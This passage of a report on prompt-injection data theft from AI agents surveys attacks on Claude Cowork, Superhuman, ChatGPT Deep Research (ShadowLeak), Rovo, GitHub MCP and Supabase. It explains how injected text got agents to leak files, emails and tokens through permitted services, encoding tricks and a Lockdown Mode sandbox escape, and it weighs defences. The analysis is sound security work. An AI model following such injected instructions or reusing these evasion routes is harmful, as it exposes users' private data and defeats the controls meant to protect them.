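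The fix also stops Claude from following links on honest websites. Claude can't go on to the next page of a long article, open a chapter from a manual's table of contents or check the sources that a report links to. Suppose Anna asks Claude to compare a supplier's three contracts, and the supplier's overview page links to each of them. Claude can read the overview, but Anna has to paste in the address of any contract that a search doesn't return.

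This loss is more noticeable than any from Microsoft's patches to Copilot, which fixed one relay at a time. In return, Anthropic closed the route for every website at once.

dyb suggests a compromise in which Claude could follow links only on sites that the user has named in the conversation. That would restore much of the lost browsing and still protect users from a malicious site that Claude finds through a search. It wouldn't protect someone who asks Claude to look at the attacker's site, as Paul did in his tests.

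Another of dyb's suggestions is to detect series of addresses that grow by one character at a time. An attacker could probably avoid this easily, because the server can give each link a random address and record which letter it stands for.

### Permitted services that store data for anyone

Developers can also restrict the fetch tool to an allowlist of domains. Willison considers this much stronger than the rule about where addresses come from, provided that nobody can use the permitted domains to get data out, a condition he calls "a tricky proposition". EchoLeak passed data through a permitted Microsoft server. Two leaks that PromptArmor reported in January 2026 used permitted services where anyone can open an account.

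Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has chosen and a limited set of internet domains. One of these domains is for Anthropic's programming interface, which Cowork needs to function.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days after Anthropic released a preview of the product. In the demonstration, the user had connected a folder of confidential property files and uploaded a Word document disguised as a skill. The document contained an injection, hidden in tiny white letters, that included the key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the injection and uploaded the largest file it could find to that account, and the software never asked the user for approval. The attacker could then question Claude about the file, which contained financial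 figures and parts of social security numbers.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for this demonstration. In a separate test, the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 also sent out customer records by the same route. Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in Claude's chat product, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged the flaw but did not fix it. Anthropic began updating the virtual machine after the Cowork report, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

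According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a proxy, a program that handles the virtual machine's internet traffic, checked where each request was going and let this one through because it was addressed to Anthropic's domain. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", because an entry permits everything the domain can do, which in this case included storing files in a stranger's account.

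The repaired proxy lets a request through to Anthropic only if it carries the token from the user's own session, so it rejects the attacker's key. Hardy's compiler had no such check on whose authority a request carried. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests from any other customer's. The repair probably inconveniences users very little, since Cowork's legitimate requests already carry the right token.

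The Superhuman leak used a Google address that the email program's policy allowed, and it needed no file upload. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains that the owner of a Google Form can create a link that submits a prefilled answer when anyone opens it. An injection in an unopened email got the assistant to put the contents of other emails into such a link and present it as an image, so the user's browser submitted the answer automatically. One response leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

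PromptArmor reported the flaw on Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday, released a first fix the next day, and by 11 January had fixed the flaws PromptArmor found later. Another flaw was that the assistant's web search could open any address. Claude's rule blocks the attack this allowed, in which the assistant could have been made to write the emails into an address on the attacker's server.

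Similar mistakes go back at least to 2023. Google's chatbot Bard could then load images only from Google's domains, but anyone could run their own program on one of them, as Willison notes in *Hacking Google Bard*. Willison also reports that in 2025 the default allowlist of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, included webhook.site, which lets people record incoming requests. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes how a Google Form could also be used to get data out of OpenAI's Codex. PromptArmor reported that flaw in April 2026, and OpenAI has fixed it.

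### What an outsider can observe

The fetch tool seemed safe partly because it was read-only. dyb objects that "read-only" describes the type of request, not which way information flows. Opening a page brings text in, but it also shows the server's owner which page was opened. The computer scientist Butler Lampson wrote about this problem in 1973, and dyb uses his term "covert channel" for a route that carries information but wasn't designed to.

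One way to test for a channel is to imagine two users who make the same request and differ only in one private fact, such as their employer. If an attacker can observe any difference between the two cases, information about that fact can leak. By this test, the order in which Claude opens pages is an outbound channel, just as an email is. The timing and number of its requests can be channels too. Even after Anthropic's fix, an attacker who owned two pages in the same search results could learn one bit by seeing which one Claude opened.

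Even with its loophole, Anthropic's rule made it much harder to steal data in bulk. Spelling out a 2,000-character email through Paul's site would take about 2,000 fetches, whereas Superhuman's assistant leaked parts of dozens of emails at once and Cowork sent a whole file. But the rule did little to protect short secrets. A six-digit login code needs only six fetches from a site with one link per digit, and a single bit can reveal whether someone has a particular illness.

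Developers can limit the number of fetches per request, though Anthropic sets no limit by default. With a limit of five, the attacker's home page uses one fetch and leaves four choices of link, which can leak at most 19 bits if each page has 27 links. With a thousand links per page, they can leak up to 40 bits, so a limit on fetches works best alongside a limit on links. OpenAI restricts outbound requests much more broadly in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that Willison welcomed.

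## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode: giving up outbound connections

Anthropic's rule limits which addresses Claude may open, but each permitted request still goes to a server that an attacker may own. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, stops most such requests from leaving OpenAI's network. With it on, ChatGPT can still read a user's private files and a stranger's text in the same context.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting on 13 February for enterprise, education, healthcare and teachers' plans. On 4 June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves.

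### What the setting turns off

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists the features it affects.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only; search results may be missing or out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web; users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep Research, which reads many sources and writes a report | Off |
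| Agent mode, which carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Canvas, a workspace for text and code | Users can't let generated code use the network |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off; ChatGPT can still work on files the user uploads |

With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads cached copies of web pages, and OpenAI says no live request leaves its network. If an injection gets the model to put private data in an address on the attacker's server, there will be no cached copy to read, and the server will receive nothing. Paul's site with one link per letter should fail too, because its owner can't see which cached pages the model reads.

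ChatGPT uses connected apps to reach services such as Gmail. On personal accounts and self-managed business accounts, Lockdown Mode stops apps from accessing outside services live or changing anything in them when doing so would conflict with its protections. The Context's *OpenAI Ships Lockdown Mode* (2026) reported in June that apps could still use data they had already synced. ChatGPT could therefore search private material without contacting the service that held it.

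In workspaces that a company manages, administrators choose which apps and actions Lockdown Mode allows, and a careless choice can reopen an outbound channel. OpenAI advises them not to allow any action in an app they don't trust, even reading, because the app's owner can see what the model searches for. It also advises against letting the model make changes in a trusted app if an attacker might see the result. An assistant that can edit a calendar, for example, could put private text in an invitation to an outside guest.

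Lockdown Mode doesn't change memory, file uploads, conversation sharing or network access in Codex. It also doesn't keep injections out of the context, since a cached page or an uploaded file can contain one. If Anna uploads a supplier's contract and asks whether it permits a price increase, hidden text in the file could still make ChatGPT give the wrong answer. OpenAI says the setting substantially reduces the risk of data theft but isn't guaranteed to prevent it. It names apps that stay enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, and new techniques as remaining sources of risk.

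### Who needs it

In its announcement, OpenAI said the setting is meant for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people don't need it. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, said it suits people whose identity, work or data puts them at higher risk, and that for them the protection is worth the lost functions.

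Willison (2026) liked the design because its limits are deterministic. Enforcing them doesn't depend on a model's output, so a prompt injection can't create an exception by manipulating a model. But he also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined attacker.

That inference seems sound, and OpenAI comes close to conceding it. In the same announcement, it introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for certain network features, explaining that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address those features' risks. OpenAI's advice to most users therefore depends both on how likely anyone is to attack them and on how well ChatGPT would resist. Attackers are less likely to single out an unimportant person, but they can send the same poisoned email to thousands of people at almost no cost.

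### ShadowLeak: a request from OpenAI's own servers

An attack from 2025 shows why OpenAI had to close these connections itself. In *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware describes how it stole data through Deep Research, which reads sources for five to thirty minutes before writing a report. Users could connect Deep Research to Gmail and let it browse the web, which gave it all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

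The researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a mailbox that also held a message containing an employee's name and address. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent read both messages. It then opened a page on the researchers' server, with the employee's details in the URL.

The attack took several attempts to develop. The agent refused direct requests to send personal details. In later attempts, it tried to open the address but often failed, or opened it without the details. It sent the details reliably only when the email included an instruction to encode them first, supposedly for security. According to Radware, the model did the encoding before the request reached the software that carried it out, so that software received only a harmless-looking string of characters.

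Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran. The email appears to be a version of the office-restructuring email that OpenAI says worked half the time. Radware had several variants and sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report, which may explain the difference.

In the image attacks on Copilot, the victim's browser made the first request, so the employer's security software had some chance of noticing or blocking it. Deep Research's browser runs in OpenAI's cloud and sent the stolen data from there straight to the attacker's server. Web filters, device monitoring and browser policies didn't help because nothing suspicious crossed the employer's network or ran on the employee's computer. The user saw no sign of the leak either. Radware also found no restriction on which addresses the agent could open, although ChatGPT did restrict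 the addresses of images.

Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) records that OpenAI patched a later Radware finding in December. Lockdown Mode would block ShadowLeak in two ways, by turning off Deep Research and by preventing ordinary browsing from contacting outside servers.

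### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Closing the outbound channel is only one way to break up the trifecta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, sets out the options as a rule for developers. Until researchers find a way to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
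- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or paying a bill. Willison's trifecta covers only data theft, so its third condition is a way to send data out. Meta's C also includes changing state, and its B includes sensitive systems as well as private data. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete company records, but can't contact anyone outside, breaks Meta's rule even though it doesn't meet the trifecta's third condition.

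Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. The developer could remove A (untrusted input) by letting the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, or remove B (access to private data) by running it in a test environment without real data. The developer could also restrict C (making changes or communicating externally) by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Lockdown Mode is closest to restricting C, because ChatGPT keeps A and B but loses most of C.

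An agent can also exchange one property for another partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the web without access to private data. The software then cuts off its communication and gives it access to internal systems. An injection from the web may still be in the context when the agent opens the private files, but the agent has no way to send them out. The cutoff must be permanent, because if the software later restored the connection, the agent would have the attacker's instructions, the private data and a route out.

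Meta makes an exception for tasks that need all three properties at once, if a person approves the agent's actions or the developer has another reliable way to check them. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that approval shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Anthropic's study of human reviewers supports this objection. Claude Code in its Manual setting nominally satisfies the exception, but it relies on that kind of review. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and that approval suits background tasks badly.

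The rule also guarantees less safety than some readers might assume. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces a diagram that labels any two of the properties together "Safe" and all three "Danger". But an agent with A and C can still send spam or vandalise a public page on a stranger's orders, even without private data. An agent with B and C could leak everything it reads if someone has tampered with the model, as Zhang and Pei did. Meta is more careful in its text, where it promises only to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection and warns that designs which follow the rule can still fail.

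In practice, it is also hard to tell whether an agent lacks a property such as outbound access. In 2026, security researchers found several products whose outbound channels were more open than their settings or isolation suggested.

### Rovo: web search off, web requests still on

Atlassian sells Jira, which companies use to track work, and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. Its assistant, Rovo, can search both with the user's permissions. Administrators can turn off Rovo's web search for a whole organisation, and they might reasonably expect this to stop Rovo from contacting outside websites.

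PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a demonstration in which a user uploaded a guide containing a hidden prompt injection and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, added what it found to a URL on the attacker's server, and opened that URL. It didn't ask for approval, and a user who came back to the chat later would see only the suggested ticket changes.

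The attack worked with web search off because the setting disabled Rovo's search but not its separate tool for opening addresses. That tool also accepted addresses the model had composed itself, which Anthropic's rule for Claude forbids. Turning off one feature can leave other routes to the same network open. Lockdown Mode avoids this particular mistake by covering browsing, images, downloads and generated code together.

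PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on 23 May 2026. According to PromptArmor, Atlassian thanked the company and assigned a case number but did not answer its later messages. When PromptArmor published its findings on 5 August, it described Rovo as still vulnerable. Three days later, The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm any fix. It also noted that only PromptArmor had reported the bypass of the web search setting, and that Atlassian's documentation doesn't make clear whether the setting covers requests Rovo composes itself. PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, but The Hacker News questions that label because the user has to upload the poisoned file and make a request.

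Atlassian did respond to a separate report from Varonis, which found that a link could open Rovo with an attacker's instructions already entered. One click was enough for Rovo to find private information and send it out in the address of an image. In the demonstration, Rovo leaked an API key stored in Confluence. Atlassian fixed this flaw on its own servers on 8 July and paid a bounty of $6,000. For the file attack, administrators can limit which apps and groups may use Rovo. On a site with several Jira products, however, blocking Rovo in only one of them doesn't remove its chat and search.

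### A shared service between isolated containers

ChatGPT runs code in containers, isolated environments that OpenAI creates for individual sessions. These containers could not connect to one another or freely use the public internet. Because code often needs ready-made packages, OpenAI supplied them through an internal service that different customers' containers could all reach.

Check Point Research, the research department of a security company, showed on 8 September 2026 that this service could carry messages between accounts. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), a German-language report, explains that any container could attach notes to an item in the package store and read notes left by others. An attacker could leave a task there from their own ChatGPT session. The victim's session would collect the task, carry it out with the victim's permissions and leave the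 result in the same place.

The victim's session first needed an instruction to look for those notes. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), the victim could introduce it by pasting in a malicious prompt, opening a shared conversation, or using a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT configured by someone else. After that, a single ordinary message was enough for ChatGPT to answer the visible question and also fetch emails from the victim's Gmail account for the attacker. The only sign was a label beside the answer, which appeared after ChatGPT had read the emails.

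Cutting the containers off from the internet kept data from reaching outside servers, but the attacker needed only a ChatGPT account to receive it. In the similar attack on Claude Cowork, the stolen files also went to a stranger's account on a permitted service. In the ChatGPT attack, however, the data never had to leave OpenAI's systems, so a monitor that watched only the connection to the public internet would not have recorded the transfer.

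OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package service, and the channel no longer worked when Check Point finished its report. Check Point also says that the same shared service played a part in the events that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had already described a different leak in March, through a hidden path from the containers to the public internet.

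It is uncertain whether Lockdown Mode would have stopped the September attack. On a personal account, it might have blocked live access to Gmail. But the channel could also carry the conversation and any uploaded files, which ChatGPT can still analyse in Lockdown Mode. If that analysis ran in the same containers, the package service would still have been reachable.

### A way out of Lockdown Mode itself

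Check Point also found a flaw in the boundary that Lockdown Mode was supposed to enforce. Within a conversation, ChatGPT can show a live preview of a web page it has written. The page may contain code, so ChatGPT puts it in a browser sandbox, where it can't read the application's data or contact outside servers without the user's consent.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes how researchers used pop-up windows to escape the preview's sandbox. ChatGPT intercepted the preview's attempts to open new windows, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups and let them run without the sandbox's restrictions. The researchers placed another page inside the preview. That page had its own copy of the browser's command for opening windows, which ChatGPT had not modified. A window opened with this command could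 contact the attacker's server and send it data from the conversation.

An attack could begin with a malicious prompt, a custom GPT or a shared chat. In the desktop application, the window could open without the user clicking anything. An attacker could use it to show a fake ChatGPT update that installed malware. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and the details became public in November. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI made the fix on its own servers.

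Lockdown Mode's rules failed because the preview left one route open. The rules were deterministic, as Willison had said, and did not rely on a model's judgment, but they depended on the rest of the application to block every route. A programmer can fix this by finding and removing the faulty permission, which is easier than correcting a model's tendency to follow injected instructions. Until someone does, the attack can work every time, and users who have turned on Lockdown Mode may trust ChatGPT with more sensitive material than they otherwise would.

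### What users give up

With Lockdown Mode on, Anna can still ask ChatGPT to summarise a contract she has uploaded, compare two drafts or rewrite a letter. She can't ask it to check a supplier's current price, book a train or spend twenty minutes researching a competitor. Cached browsing is a partial substitute, but VPNCentral's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Limits Web Access* says it may miss new or rarely indexed pages and work poorly on pages that require a login or change for each visitor. On a personal account, ChatGPT's finance and shopping features are also unavailable.

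The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* concludes that the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. Willison, however, thinks that restricting outbound channels reduces usefulness far less than removing either of the other two conditions. Both can be right if someone mostly asks questions about documents they already have. But for someone who uses ChatGPT mainly as an agent, the mode removes their main use for it.

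Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which makes it less restrictive but requires them to recognise when a chat is safe. Memory still works in Lockdown Mode, so a detail that ChatGPT remembers from a protected chat could later appear in an unprotected one. An injection might carry over in the same way, as one did through the stored notes in Greshake and colleagues' test application.

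Nobody seems to have measured how much less useful ChatGPT is in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI lists the affected features but not the share of tasks that fail, and no published data supports Stuckey's judgement that the loss is worthwhile for people at high risk. Researchers could run a set of office tasks with the setting on and off, and count failures separately for tasks that need only uploaded documents, those that need information from the web, and those that need an action in another service. A single average would mean little, because the loss could be close to zero for the first kind of task and close to total for the last.

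## GitHub and database assistants: limiting which records the model can reach

Lockdown Mode leaves private data in the model's context and blocks most of the ways it could leak. Developers can also restrict which data the model can reach. A programming agent often starts a task with no private data in its context, but it has a credential, such as an access token or a database login, that lets it fetch private records. In 2025, security researchers showed that text written by a stranger could get such agents to fetch and publish private data from GitHub and Supabase. The amount of data at risk depended on the credential's scope, meaning which records it lets the agent read and what changes it lets the agent make.

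### The Model Context Protocol

Both agents connected to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compares the protocol to a USB-C port, which works with many devices.

An MCP server is a program that offers a service's functions as tools. The assistant's application gets the tool descriptions from the server and sends it the model's requests. The server carries out those requests with the user's credential. The service checks that the credential permits each request, but it has no way to check whether the request serves the user's purpose or a stranger's.

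Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. A year later there were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot support the standard.

MCP leaves most decisions about access to the people who build and install the servers. IntuitionLabs notes that authorisation is optional in the specification, and quotes the US National Security Agency's finding that MCP has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts. In November 2025 the standard added incremental consent, which lets an application start with few permissions and ask the user for more when a task needs them (Model Context Protocol, 2025). An injection can also trigger such a request, so the user still has to notice that the task doesn't need the extra access.

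### A public issue and private repositories

Programmers store code on GitHub in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can open an issue, such as a bug report, on most public repositories. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, of the security company Invariant Labs, used an issue to steal information from private repositories.

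Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a test on an account set up with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories. The testers opened an issue on the game, suggesting that its author deserved more recognition and requesting a section about the author based on the introductory files in all of the author's repositories. The account's owner then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues.

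The agent read the issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the public one. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. Because anyone could read the pull request, it served as the outbound channel for the private data. A list of permitted domains would not have stopped the leak, because the agent contacted only GitHub, the service it was supposed to use.

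Claude Desktop normally asks the user to approve each tool call, so a careful user could have stopped the attack. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspected many users choose to always allow the calls.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could read the private repositories because GitHub's server worked through the user's account. The attack didn't exploit a bug in the server, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching it. This single server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta, whereas Willison had worried about users who combine tools from several vendors.

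### One repository per session, and other limits

Invariant Labs proposed a rule that an agent may use only one repository per session, and it sells the software that enforces the rule. The software runs between the agent and the server, compares each request with earlier ones, and stops the agent if the repository or its owner has changed. Under this rule, the agent could not have opened a private repository after reading the issue on the game. It could still have created a pull request, but could not have put anything from the private repositories in it.

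The rule makes work that spans repositories harder. For example, a developer who wants to copy a fix from a private library into a public project has to use two sessions and move the code between them. The rule also covers only the tools on its list. A tool that searches all of a user's repositories at once would need a separate restriction, because its requests don't specify one particular repository.

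A token with narrower permissions can have much the same effect without extra software. GitHub advises users, in the instructions for its server, to grant only the necessary permissions and to create separate tokens for different projects. If the token in the demonstration had covered only the game's repository, GitHub would have refused every request for a private one. Invariant Labs considers such permissions too rigid because the user has to change the token whenever the work moves to another repository.

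In August, GitHub (2025) also announced that its server would block passwords and keys it recognised in tool calls involving public repositories. This would not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move abroad has no recognisable format. In December, GitHub (2025) introduced a filter that removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests, but it does not remove instructions written in visible text.

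The December update also included an optional Lockdown mode, which works differently from ChatGPT's setting of the same name. In public repositories, it hides text written by people who don't have permission to change the code. This removes untrusted content but leaves the outbound channel open. It would have stopped the Invariant Labs attack, but it would also have hidden every outsider's bug report when the user asked the agent to read the issues. For a popular public project, those reports may be most of what the maintainers want help with.

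A similar attack worked in 2026 on Agentic Workflows, a newer GitHub product that runs agents automatically, for example to sort new issues. Levi's *GitLost* describes how Noma Security posted an issue on an organisation's public repository and obtained data from its private ones. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent had read access across the whole organisation and published the data in a public comment. Cross found no confirmed attacks outside the demonstration. It is unclear whether GitHub has fixed the flaw, although its Lockdown mode is also available for these workflows.

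Agents have also published private material on GitHub outside such demonstrations. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records.

### When strangers' text enters a private system

An agent limited to one private repository may still read text written by strangers. Many companies connect Zendesk, which handles customers' support emails, to Jira, so that an email from a stranger automatically becomes an internal ticket. Willison describes an attack by Zenity Labs that used this connection. A developer asked Cursor, a programming tool with an AI agent, to look at a ticket. Encoded instructions in the ticket led the agent to search the developer's code for an access token and send it to an outside website.

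Models often refuse to steal access tokens, so the instructions gave the token a harmless name and described what it looked like. Limiting each session to one repository would not have prevented the theft, because the token was in the code the developer was already working on.

Cursor called this a known issue and advised users to choose MCP servers that access trusted content. Willison thinks this is hard because strangers' text can reach an agent in many ways. Keeping the token out of the repository would have protected it regardless of what the agent read.

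### A support ticket and a database role

Supabase provides databases for websites and apps. These databases store information in tables, with a row for each record. They support row-level security, a set of rules that determine which rows each role (a database account with its own permissions) may read or change. In a customer support system, for example, a rule might let customers read only the messages in their own tickets.

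Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a demonstration by the security company General Analysis in which a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor's agent connects through Supabase's MCP server with a role called service_role, which row-level security doesn't restrict. One ticket, written by an attacker, contains instructions to read a private table of integration tokens, which are keys for other services, and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The agent follows the instructions, and the attacker opens the ticket and reads the keys.

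The data left through a new row in the table of support messages, which the website displayed to the attacker as a reply. As with ChatGPT's shared package service, a monitor that checks for connections to unfamiliar servers would not have detected the leak.

Pomerium, a company that sells access controls, compares the permissions of the customer, the human support worker and the agent. The customer could only create a ticket and add messages to it. The support worker could read and answer tickets but had no access to the sensitive tables, so a worker who believed the attacker's message could not have carried out its instructions. Only the agent could run any query on any table.

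Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but conceded that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. The database applied its rules correctly. Those rules restricted customers' access to private data, but they don't restrict service_role, the role the agent used. Supabase said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

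### Read-only access, narrower roles and test data

Supabase first tried to make the model more resistant to instructions in the data by surrounding query results with warnings against following them. It also experimented with classifiers. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and recommended limiting the agent's access as well.

In read-only mode, the database runs every query under a role that can't change anything, and the server turns off its other tools for making changes. The agent in the demonstration could still have read the integration tokens, but it could not have written them into the ticket. Willison notes that this removes the outbound channel, but a programming agent may still be able to send data out by opening web pages or using other MCP servers. Read-only mode also restricts legitimate work, so the agent can list and count tickets but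 can't post a reply or add a column.

Developers also have to make sure the settings that limit access are on. Supabase recommends making the server read-only and restricting it to one project, and its setup pages add both settings to the server's address. If a developer leaves them out, the server allows changes and can reach every project in the organisation.

Giving the agent the support worker's narrower role would also have protected the tokens, because that role can read and answer tickets but can't open the token table. It can still read other customers' tickets, so an injection could make the agent copy their messages into the attacker's ticket. Preventing this would require a role that can read only the records of the customer whose ticket the agent is handling. David C's rule about privileges, described earlier, would lead to the same restriction. The agent could then still draft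 a reply, but it couldn't check whether other customers had reported the same fault.

Supabase's main server doesn't yet make such narrow access easy. According to the company's documentation, developers who set up the login manually must grant write access to every available scope, though Supabase plans to offer finer control. Supabase also offers a separate server that connects an app's own users through the app's ordinary API.

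Supabase's strongest advice is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the records of real customers. It recommends using a test database with invented or anonymised records instead, which leaves an attacker nothing private to steal. But then the agent can't list real support tickets, which is what the developer in the demonstration wanted. Supabase acknowledges that many people who build apps on their own with AI have no separate test database.

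### Six patterns for limiting an agent

Beurer-Kellner, one of the researchers behind the GitHub attack, also worked with Buesser and other colleagues on a more general approach, described in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). They consider it unlikely that general-purpose agents that depend on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose building agents for narrower purposes. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

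| Pattern | How it works | What an injection in outside data can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing to the model, which doesn't read the data |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Alter what a call contains, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no, for another step to combine | Falsify the answer about its own document |
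| Dual LLM | A model with tools gives the reading to a second model that has none | Distort what the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, and software runs it on the outside data | Distort the data that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the context once the model has turned it into a query | Affect the answer, if the model reads the query's results |

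Context minimisation mainly protects against injections in the user's own request, such as text copied from a malicious website. CaMeL implements the code-then-execute pattern.

The patterns aim to keep untrusted text from influencing a model's decisions, and several also keep private data away from the model. A support ticket can be both untrusted and private, because a stranger wrote it and it may contain a customer's address. If no model reads the ticket, an attacker can't use it to give the model instructions, and the model can't leak the address.

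### Writing a query without seeing the rows

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to an agent that answers questions from databases. In the usual design, the model writes an SQL query, reads the returned rows and decides whether they answer the question. It may also write Python code to analyse them or draw a chart. If the result isn't good enough, the model changes the query and tries again.

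In the safer design, no model reads the rows. To write a useful query, the model still needs to know the names of the tables and columns, and a strict version would show it only those names and the user's question. Suppose Anna's company has a table called orders, with columns for the due date and the shipping date, and a table called tickets, with a column for the customer's message. A manager asks how many orders due in November shipped late. The model can write:

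```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM orders
WHERE shipped_date > due_date
  AND due_date >= '2026-11-01'
  AND due_date < '2026-12-01';
```

Ordinary software runs the query and shows the manager the number. The model doesn't see the number or any of the orders. Of the four arrangements described at the start, this one keeps the model farthest from the data, and it would also have stopped the Supabase attack. The model would have written a query for the latest tickets, and the developer would have seen the attacker's instructions on the screen as part of a strange ticket.

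Now suppose the manager asks why customers are angry. The reasons appear only in the customers' messages. The model can write a query that retrieves the messages, but the manager then has to read them all. A query could instead count words such as "late" or "broken", but it would miss a customer who writes that they have been waiting for their parcel since August. Summarizing the reasons requires interpreting the messages, which this design doesn't let a model do.

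The model can get even simple questions wrong when it can't see the query results. The query above misses any order that hasn't shipped, because the shipping date is blank and SQL doesn't count a row when a comparison involves a blank value. A model that could look at a few rows might notice the blanks and correct the query. The model also can't check whether a result of zero late orders in "Northern Ireland" means there are none or that the database stores the region as "NI". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues identify this loss of feedback as the design's main drawback. They say the assistant can still write one query and display its results as well as before, but they base this on reasoning, not on tests.

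The map-reduce pattern could restore part of the summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest it for product reviews. A model reads each review in isolation and assigns it to fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and software combines the results. For the tickets, the categories might be late delivery, damaged goods, wrong price, poor service and other. The manager would learn how many customers complained about each.

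An attacker could then cause their own ticket to be put in the wrong category, but couldn't change how the model classified other tickets. The model that read the ticket would have no other customer's data to leak. However, an attacker could distort the totals by sending many tickets, and an unexpected cause of complaints would be hidden in the "other" category. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking a model to propose the categories, which helps only if it proposes the right ones. This arrangement also gives a model some access to the data again, since one has to read each message.

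### The risk in the query itself

A model that never sees the rows can still write a harmful query. If the manager pastes in a customer's email and asks how many others had the same problem, an instruction in the email could make the model write a query that copies private records into a ticket the customer can read, as in the Supabase attack. The database therefore needs to run the query under a read-only role with no more access than the manager has.

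A read-only database role may not prevent leaks. Some databases have extensions that let a query open a web address, and a query that only reads could use one to send private data to an attacker's server. An administrator has to remove such extensions or deny the role access to them.

The software also has to limit what it sends the model when a query fails, because error messages can contain private data. If a query tries to convert a customer's message into a number, the database may quote the message in its error report. If the software then passes the report to the model to help it correct the query, the model receives the quoted text too. Returning only a standard error code avoids this but gives the model less help. Table and column names can create the same problem if customers can choose them, as in some programs with custom fields.

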